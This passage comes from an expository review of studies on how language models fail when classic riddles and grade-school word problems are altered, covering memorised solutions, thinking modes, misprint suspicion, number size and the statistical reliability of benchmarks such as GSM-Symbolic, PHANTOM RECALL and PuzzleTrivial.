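The models in that study gave only short explanations, so it is hard to see where their answers went wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) published longer answers from models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small edits to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that each became trivial, and tested both thinking models and ordinary ones.

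In one of the original puzzles, four people want to cross a river in a boat that can carry 100 kg. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40, and they have 20 kg of supplies. The question is how many crossings they need. In the trivial version the boat can carry 300 kg. Everything together weighs 290 kg, so they need one crossing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a thinking model, answered in five steps:

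1. It added up the weights, got 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. In the same sentence it claimed that they could not all go at once, because the boat could carry only 300 kg.
2. It proposed keeping the boat as full as possible on the way over and sending the lightest person back with it.
3. It listed five trips. Chris and Dusty cross, Dusty returns, Alex and Brook cross, Chris returns, and finally Chris, Dusty and the supplies cross.
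4. It gave the total as five crossings.
5. It argued that fewer would not do. Alex and Brook weigh 170 kg together, which leaves 130 kg, and it claimed that this was not enough for Chris, Dusty and the supplies. They weigh 120 kg.

The model starts following the remembered puzzle in the second half of step 1. By then it has already done the only calculation the problem needs, and the result contradicts the claim it makes next. It then uses the original puzzle's method of sending people back and forth, and in step 5 it justifies that method with a false comparison.

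The final answer is wrong for both puzzles. With a 100 kg limit the minimum is nine crossings, because Alex and Brook must each cross alone, and each time someone must already be on the far side to bring the boat back. If the model had assumed that "300" was a misprint for "100", it should have answered nine and not put Alex and Brook in the boat together. It seems to have recalled the usual kind of solution to such puzzles and then filled in the details from the new text.

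In one riddle, a duck has two others ahead of it, another has two behind it and one is in the middle, so three ducks in a row are enough. An altered version has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. OpenAI's o1, a thinking model, answered three and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

### The same logic in a different description

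All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1's from 86.7% to 59.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%. o3's score fell least, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Four people marked the answers and checked them for material carried over from the original puzzle, which they found in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. Twenty-two of o1's answers were wrong and gave a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

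Scoring only the final answer would miss some of these cases. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and the proof uses a quantity that stays constant modulo 3. In the trivial version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it went through the old proof and found that the contradiction no longer appeared, without ever mentioning that the chameleons could be paired off.

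People writing the trivial puzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if they did not. The set therefore consists of edits that had already misled some model, so these percentages do not estimate how often an arbitrary edit would mislead one.

A low score on a trivial puzzle could also mean that the model cannot do the reasoning at all. To test this, Malek and colleagues had language models rewrite 64 of the trivial puzzles with simple answers, changing the setting but keeping the logic. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs who change allegiance when they meet. People then checked the new versions and edited some.

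| Model | Thinking model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| o1 | yes | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 72% | 55% | 66% |
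| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | yes | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better with the new description, by 5 (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). Since the logic is the same, the familiar wording must cause at least some of the failures. A 5-point difference is only about three puzzles, so the agreement among the nine models is stronger evidence than any single model's result.

The way the researchers selected the puzzles widens the difference in scores. They kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that had rewritten it also solved it, and they had chosen the trivial puzzles because models failed on them. Even with the new description, o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 points it had lost, which suggests that it found some of the trivial puzzles hard for reasons other than memory. On these 64 puzzles, o3 had no variant gap.

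### Variants with more than one good answer

An altered riddle works as a test only if its intended answer is clearly the best one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants created from 25 classic puzzles. Among the six closed models, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models, all fairly small, ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

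The researchers describe the leading models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but they do not give a score for each model, so readers cannot calculate the gap between each model's scores on the originals and the variants. They also conclude that people do better than the models on the variants, but they do not report how many variants people solved. The "human" accuracies in their charts come from three people who marked the models' answers.

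Some of the intended answers are disputable. In one variant, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses at once without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet". The intended answer is that the dog is bald. The original riddle's answer, that the river is frozen, fits badly with a hot day, but the bald dog is also a trick answer, so a model has to look for a trick to solve the puzzle. Under the marking rules, an answer was correct only if it matched the intended one, even when another explanation was plausible.

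The wording of an edit can make the right answer obvious or hard to find, as a riddle about a condemned man shows. He must choose between a room on fire, a room with killers and a room with lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues and Fascendini and colleagues both changed three years to three days. Fascendini and colleagues also made the first room empty, so the right answer is obvious. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' version, the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires", and it is supposed to be safe because the fire is in a fireplace. A careful reader might not find that answer either, but the models that chose the lions were still wrong to claim that three days without food would have killed the lions or left them harmless.

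How answers are marked can change the scores considerably. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found valid alternatives among the responses and accepted those too. This raised the human score on genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. Under both sets of rules, the models did worse on altered riddles and people did better, so the main finding did not depend on the choice. PHANTOM RECALL has no such second marking, so it is unclear how much of the models' error rate of 40% or more comes from disputed answers.

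Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. Their prompt tells the model to read the problem twice and list what it states, to solve it step by step, and then to check the answer against the question. It also forbids memorised solutions, assumptions about anything unstated, and "standard" interpretations that the text does not call for. On the 149 variants, this raised the accuracy of all five open models:

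| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The researchers report an improvement of about 10% for the closed models, without a breakdown. The gains are real but small, and the best open model still missed 44% of the variants. The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompt in response to failures on benchmark problems. They also did not report the prompt's effect on accuracy on the original puzzles, which a ban on memorised solutions could lower. Other remedies, such as longer reasoning or a vote among several answers, are not specific to riddles.

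### Infertile rabbits and the thinking switch

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that thinking models did better than non-thinking models in each closed-model family, but they compared different models: o3 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first model in each pair may have done better because it is stronger in general. A fair test would turn thinking on and off in the same model.

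Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, ran that test. Their PuzzleTrivial set has 80 questions based on ten well-known puzzles, and each model answered every question 16 times. The results for the four models with a thinking switch were:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
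| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score and lowered the scores of the other three models by 20 to 31 points. This is surprising, because thinking should give a model a chance to detect what has changed in the riddle.

One of the questions alters the rabbit puzzle that gave rise to the Fibonacci numbers. In the original, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it is mature, each new pair does the same, and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of pairs stays at one. A model that answered without thinking got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and calculated Fibonacci numbers.

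The Qwen3 models often seem to have taken account of a question's conditions early in an answer and then given a final answer that ignored them. Jang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the early part of each answer reflected the question's conditions. For Qwen3-32B, 96% of answers did so with thinking on, compared with 84% with it off. Among those answers, however, only 38% were correct with thinking on, compared with 74% with it off.

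They also measured how far the reasoning drifted towards the original problem's solution. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs, converted each paragraph into a vector that represents its meaning, and counted how many were closer to the original solution than to the altered problem's solution. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the share of these paragraphs rose towards the end. The measure is rough because the two solutions share much of their vocabulary, and it does not show that the drift caused the errors.

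The marking may exaggerate the harm from thinking. Some of the edits left several valid answers, so the researchers added instructions, such as asking for the simplest valid solution. One question asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, and the intended answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. Filling the 5-gallon jug and pouring from it to fill the 2-gallon jug also works. A model that thinks for longer is more likely to find a roundabout solution like this, and the judge might mark it wrong.

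Malek and colleagues' results on different puzzles provide a partial check. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53% of their 64 trivial puzzles, but its thinking counterpart solved only 36%, although the two were almost equal on the originals. The thinking version also scored 22 points lower on the rewritten puzzles, which had no familiar wording to mislead it, so memory of the original cannot be the only cause. However, o3, also a thinking model, had the best score on the trivial puzzles.

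In these four studies, thinking did not reliably keep models from giving a remembered solution, and some models did worse with it. But every model tested with thinking on dates from spring 2025 or earlier, and Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models only with thinking off. The studies therefore do not show how a 2026 model does on altered riddles when it thinks first.

### Whether the asker misquoted the riddle

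The old answer may be a reasonable response to an altered riddle, because the change can look like the asker's mistake. In one famous riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident. The father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother. Someone might instead write that the surgeon is the boy's father and ask how the surgeon is related to the boy. Since the text already contains the answer, a reader who knows the original riddle may suspect a slip.

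The suspicion is more reasonable when the slip is more likely. Suppose 1,000 people type out the riddle, 990 intending the original and 10 intending the version with the father. If 1% of the first group write "father" by mistake, that adds about 10 texts, so a text with "father" is about as likely to be a slip as not. If only one in 10,000 makes the mistake, about 99% of the texts with "father" are deliberate. People can easily write Monday instead of Sunday in the cowboy riddle by mistake, but they are much less likely to write by mistake that a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile.

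Models do sometimes reason this way. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often assumed the input contained typing errors, translation mistakes or other faults. When one question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), a model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In a variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the model must give the probability that two of them collide. The intended answer is zero. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the original answer, 3/4. That interpretation seems fair, since a random choice requires more than one option.

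If suspicion of a misprint were the main cause, telling the model that there is no misprint should prevent most of the errors. Jang and colleagues tested this only on mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B, by adding a note that the question contained no typing errors and that the model must follow it as written. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording of the note. On a second set of altered problems, it rose from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5%. On the original AIME problems, the model scored 72.8% without a note and between 69.9% and 75.7% with one.

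With the best note, the model scored close to the 43.4% it got on the altered AIME problems with thinking off. Suspicion of misprints may therefore explain much of why thinking lowered its score on those problems, but most of the gap between its scores on the altered and original problems remained. The margins of error are around 8 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these four studies tested the same note on riddles.

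The rewritten puzzles of Malek and colleagues do not show which explanation is right, because both predict better scores on them. A puzzle about football fans does not resemble a famous text, so a model has no original to retrieve and no reason to suspect a misquotation. The models' written reasoning is more informative, but it contains evidence for each explanation. The model that reread the ants' instructions was correcting a supposed error. But the one that sent 170 kg across in a boat was not solving the original puzzle either.

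Even when a model rightly suspects a mistake in the riddle, it would do better to answer the text as written and add that the usual version is different, rather than answer the usual version without comment. Fascendini and colleagues ruled this out by asking for one definitive answer, so we can't tell from their results whether a model missed the change or noticed it and guessed that it was a mistake.

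### How much thirty riddles can show

Riddles are unusual texts because they are short, people copy them with few changes, and their answers are meant to be surprising. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to other tasks in which a model has to choose a strategy. A similar conflict can occur in everyday questions, such as one that circulated in 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The wrong answer in this case comes from a common pattern of advice rather than a famous text, so a failure would be closer to general shortcut learning than to recall of a particular riddle.

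The samples are also smaller than they look. Collecting ten answers to each riddle makes the estimate for that riddle more precise but does not increase the number of riddles tested. If the 149 variants in PHANTOM RECALL were independent, the 95% margin of error on o3's score would be about 8 points. They come from only 25 puzzles, so the true margin is probably wider. PuzzleTrivial's 80 questions come from only ten puzzles.

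The four collections also overlap. The hungry lions, the water jugs and the search for a counterfeit coin among twelve each appear in two of them. A developer who trained a model on a few dozen of these altered puzzles could raise its scores on several of the tests without improving its answers to newly altered versions of other puzzles.

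## Arithmetic word problems with changed numbers, names and clauses

People write altered riddles by hand, which keeps the collections small. Arithmetic word problems are easier to vary, because a program can put new numbers into a problem and calculate the new answer. Most of this research starts from GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The problems require only the four basic operations.

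By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of the test problems in GSM8K, which was so widely used that some of its problems had probably entered training data. GSM1k, a newly written set in the same style and at the same difficulty, was an early attempt to detect the effect of this contamination. Its creators did not release it, so other researchers could not test later models on it. With templates, anyone could generate new test problems.

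### From one problem to fifty

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the GSM8K test problems into templates. In one of them, a child has building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and then gets a tube of bouncy balls. The problem gives the first three counts and the new total, and asks how many balls were in the tube. The template has blanks for the names and numbers and requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. A re-examination of the study, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, lists the original numbers beside the ranges from which the template draws new ones:

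| Blank | Original number | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

The answer to the original is 62 − 48 = 14. A variant could have 80 blocks, 60 stuffed animals, 45 rings and 300 toys in all, and the same steps give 300 − 185 = 115.

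Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and arranged them in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. They checked ten variants per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They gave each model eight worked examples, and it then wrote a chain of thought. Only two of the 25 models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were reasoning models.

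### What the 2024 study found

The table gives scores for ten of the 25 models. The last column gives their scores on GSM-NoOp, another version that adds to each problem a clause that should not affect the answer.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variant gap (points) | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 | 63.1% |
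| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 3.3 | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 3.7 | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 4.3 | 18.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 | 20.4% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5 | 10.1% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models but lowered the accuracy of some small ones by more than 11 points. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, accuracy stayed close to its level on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered it further. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered it far more, and the paper's best-known figure, a fall of up to 65%, refers to this change. That figure is in percentage points, since Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 18%.

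They concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The small gaps of the strongest models fit this conclusion poorly, so much of the evidence for it comes from the problems with irrelevant clauses.

Some of the published scores also look wrong. In five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, both models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants. Gemma 7B solved 50% of the originals and its tuned version 33%, yet both have 25.6% on the variants. The most likely explanation is a copying error, which would give Gemma 7B a false drop of 24 points and Llama 3 8B a false gain of 14.

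### How far chance can move a score

A model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. If a model solves a share p of such questions in the long run, the standard error of its score on n of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error on a 100-question test is 2.2 percentage points. At a true accuracy of 50%, it is 5 points. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy between 89% and 98%.

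Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that accuracy varied across the 50 sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. The article in ICLR Blogposts argues that chance alone should produce such differences, because a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will make more of them in some sets than in others. At an accuracy of 82.1%, chance would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points between sets, and the measured value was 3.4. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the best and worst of 50 sets are typically about 15 points apart.

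The measured value is slightly lower than the formula predicts because the templates differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half the templates and never solves the rest. Every set then gives exactly 50%, with no variation at all. In general, if p_t is the chance of solving a variant of template t and p is the average of these chances, the variance of a set's accuracy is

$$\frac{p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(p_t)}{n}.$$

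Chance also affects the comparison with the originals. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 variant scores differed from the original score, they treated the original score as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average over 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point gap from the original score appears to be twelve standard errors. But the original score of 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points. Once that is included, the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. In a later version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but dispute the assumptions.

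The ICLR Blogposts article compared the two scores model by model. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results, Gemma 7B's worse score and Llama 3 8B's better one, depend on the scores that look like copying errors.

With so few questions, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. For a model with about 85% accuracy, reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 400 original problems, even with unlimited variants of each. The article therefore also tested whether models as a group did worse on the variants. It used seven models, one from each family, to avoid counting closely related models several times. The group scored lower on the variants, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 for the largest models and 0.039 for the smallest.

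### Fifty variants are not fifty new problems

The 5,000 variants contain less information than their number suggests. A model that doesn't know how to handle a price that changes after ten minutes will fail most of the 50 variants with such a price. If the results on two variants of one template have a correlation of 0.5, then 5,000 answers say about as much about a model's accuracy on grade-school problems in general as

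$$\frac{5000}{1 + 49 \times 0.5} \approx 196$$

answers to unrelated problems.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took this into account when they re-tested 20 of the open-weight models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used a mixed model, a regression in which some terms describe a general effect and others describe the peculiarities of individual items. If P is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, their equation is

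$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t .$$

V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so β₁ measures the effect of being a variant. The term u_t, which is the same for an original and all its variants, accounts for the difficulty of template t. To estimate the uncertainty in β₁, the researchers drew 100 whole templates at random with replacement, which kept related answers together, and refitted the equation. They repeated this 2,000 times.

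The result is an odds ratio, which was 0.33 for Phi-3.5-mini. If the model would solve the original form of a template 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), it would solve a variant about 75% of the time (odds of about 3 to 1).

The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even if no model had a real gap. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's gap of 20 points remained significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the 2024 study implied.

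The paper's table supports a milder conclusion. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance variation in each model separately is unlikely to produce so consistent a pattern. But all 20 answered the same 100 originals, and if those happen to be easier than their variants, every model will show a gap whether or not it has memorised anything.

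The re-test also shows that such scores are unstable. Długosz and colleagues tried to reproduce the original procedure, but their scores on the 100 original problems differed from the published ones by up to 22 points. They suspect changes in the downloadable models or small differences in the prompt. For Gemma 7B they found a gap of 0.3 points instead of 24, and for Llama 3 8B a loss of 7.6 points instead of a gain of 14. These differences would be expected if the published scores for the two models were wrong.

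### Larger numbers in the variants

The toy template gives a reason to think the variants are harder. Its ranges exclude the original total of 62 and answer of 14, so it cannot produce the original problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge a slight increase in the numbers but consider it too small to matter.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that the numbers in the variants are clearly larger overall. At the size where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

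To measure how the size of the numbers affects accuracy, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, a total that grows by one for every extra digit. The total is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.8 for the variant with 300 toys. They then added this total to the mixed-model regression. Larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four of the eight language models that had a significant gap. In four of the eight, the gap was no longer significant once the regression included the total.

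The article in ICLR Blogposts estimated the same effect from plain additions. It measured how often two small models made mistakes in sums of different lengths and applied those error rates to the three operations in the toy problem. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole gap in the 2024 study. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers a single template, and a model's error rate may be different in a written solution than in a bare sum.

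Whether an arithmetic slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Both re-examinations say it does not, because the model has still chosen the right operations. The distinction may not matter to a user who needs the right answer, but it matters for judging the claim that models were reciting memorised solutions.

Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes by changing how the eight worked examples were written. One version reworded the solutions, one set out the given quantities and the goal before each solution, and two asked for Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The gaps for five of the models under the three most different prompts were as follows:

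| Model | Original prompt | Quantities and goal set out first | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 17.0 | −3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | −2.5 | 0.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.3 | −3.9 |

Phi-2 seems to have had trouble mainly with the calculations, since its gap disappeared when Python did them. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, larger numbers did not explain the gap under the original prompt, and the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was patterns learned from training data. These diagnoses are tentative because they chose the eight models for their large gaps under one prompt, and gaps selected this way tend to be smaller when measured again. A new prompt can also lower accuracy. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 16% when the examples set out the quantities first, partly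 because it often gave no answer.

### Clauses that add steps

Adding a clause can also make a problem longer. In one template from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

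| Model | No added clause | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |

Problems with more clauses are harder, so lower scores on them do not by themselves indicate memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead cite the fact that accuracy falls faster with each added clause. They also report that scores vary more between sets as problems get longer, and suggest that this is because longer problems are harder to match to a remembered pattern. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that sampling error could also produce this wider variation, because it depends on p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, and this grows as accuracy falls from 95% towards 50%.

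It also suggests that errors in successive operations multiply, which explains part of the decline but not its acceleration. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with the first added clause. If the second had reduced it by the same factor, accuracy would have been about 51%, not 44.8%. However, the second clause in the telephone problem requires a comparison as well as a multiplication, so it may add more work than the first. The original study did not count the operations each clause added.

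The two extra clauses made no clear difference to o1-preview's results. This is an early sign that long reasoning helps when a familiar kind of problem only gets longer.

### A clause that should change nothing

The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation") caused the largest drops in accuracy. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

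In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at given current prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now. The problem also includes the statement that, due to inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and gave that total. Mirzadeh and colleagues see such answers as evidence that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

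They also tried to teach the models to ignore irrelevant clauses. In one experiment, the eight worked examples were variants of the test question without the irrelevant clause. In another, the examples were different problems that each contained a clause to ignore. Neither set helped Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 much, though some weaker models improved considerably with the first. The re-examinations did not overturn the main finding. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, every model did significantly worse with the clauses than on the original problems.

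Statistical significance does not show whether the clauses are irrelevant. People usually mention a fact because it matters, and a reader of a school problem has even more reason to expect this. If a shopkeeper says that some of the apples are bruised and then asks how many there are to sell, it is sensible to subtract the bruised ones. The kiwi question, however, asks only how many kiwis Oliver has, so a small kiwi should count. Other clauses could be read as relevant or irrelevant, much as an altered riddle can be read as a new question or a misquotation.

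An informal replication from March 2026 tested this explanation. The GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses meant to be irrelevant for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them after seeing eight worked examples. On the full set, the losses were about as large as in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged which clauses were irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that a reviewer had reclassified three of a basketball player's shots. On the questions whose clauses passed, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

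GPT-4o was the strongest conventional model in the original study, so this result bears on the old finding and not only on progress since. It suggests that ambiguity caused much of the loss. But the filter has problems of its own:

- It kept only 117 of the 945 questions. With 95% accuracy on 117 questions, the standard error is 2 points, so the replication rules out a loss of 30 points but not one of 3 or 4.
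- A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses where GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.32 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). They agreed on roughly 73% of the clauses, and chance alone would give about 61%.
- A language model decided which clauses were irrelevant. It may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore, such as a remark that some of the boys in a problem have sisters there, and rejected those that mislead them.

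The third problem is the most serious, because such a filter could make the loss disappear even if models were worse than people at recognising irrelevant facts. The losses were indistinguishable from zero whichever judge made the selection, but both judges are language models. It would be fairer to have people solve the questions without knowing their purpose, and keep a clause if nearly all of them ignored it. Until someone does this, GSM-NoOp is better evidence that models try to use every fact they are given than that they cannot reason. o1-preview's answer to the inflation question is still plainly wrong, since the question asks for the price now.

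### How many sisters Alice's brother has

The "Alice in Wonderland" problem is much shorter and has no large numbers or superfluous facts. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used four versions that differed only in N and M, neither above 7. They gave each model every version at least 30 times under each of several prompts.

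Most conventional models from 2023 and 2024 did badly. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4, and several models never gave a correct answer. Accuracy differed greatly between versions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so chance cannot explain this difference.

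Three control problems began with the same description of the family and changed only the question:

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Seeing that the sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models that nearly always failed the main problem did well on all three control problems, and most of the differences between versions disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add, and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they did not reliably take her brother's point of view and count her among his sisters. The controls make this result stronger than a difference in scores between versions would be alone, but it covers only one puzzle and a handful of number pairs.

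The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly all the versions, whether they named Alice or Bob. Its accuracy dropped sharply on a newer version that included both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions of that problem, but stayed poor on the one with both names. The experiment shows only that contamination could explain Claude's scores, and a month is a short time for a new problem to reach a model's training data.

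Reasoning models did better than conventional models on three less-known versions of the problem, which Nezhurina and colleagues used to reduce the risk of contamination. One version was about friends instead of siblings, and the other two had more people and relationships. The largest conventional models averaged below 20%, while most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters or more scored between 30% and 60%. o1-preview and o3-mini exceeded 70% and varied little between versions. The accuracy of the other reasoning models still depended strongly on the numbers in the problem.

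Scores on the friends version bore little relation to scores on difficult mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 94% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 0.3% of the questions about friends. DeepSeek-R1 itself solved 97% of MATH-500 and 59% of the friends questions. A score as low as 0.3% suggests that the model consistently solved a different problem, perhaps because it read the text differently. Nezhurina and colleagues added a sentence to remove ambiguity from this version and regard the original as easy for adults, but they report no human scores. Every model in these tests dates from 2025 or earlier.

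### Stronger and weaker changes to the same problems

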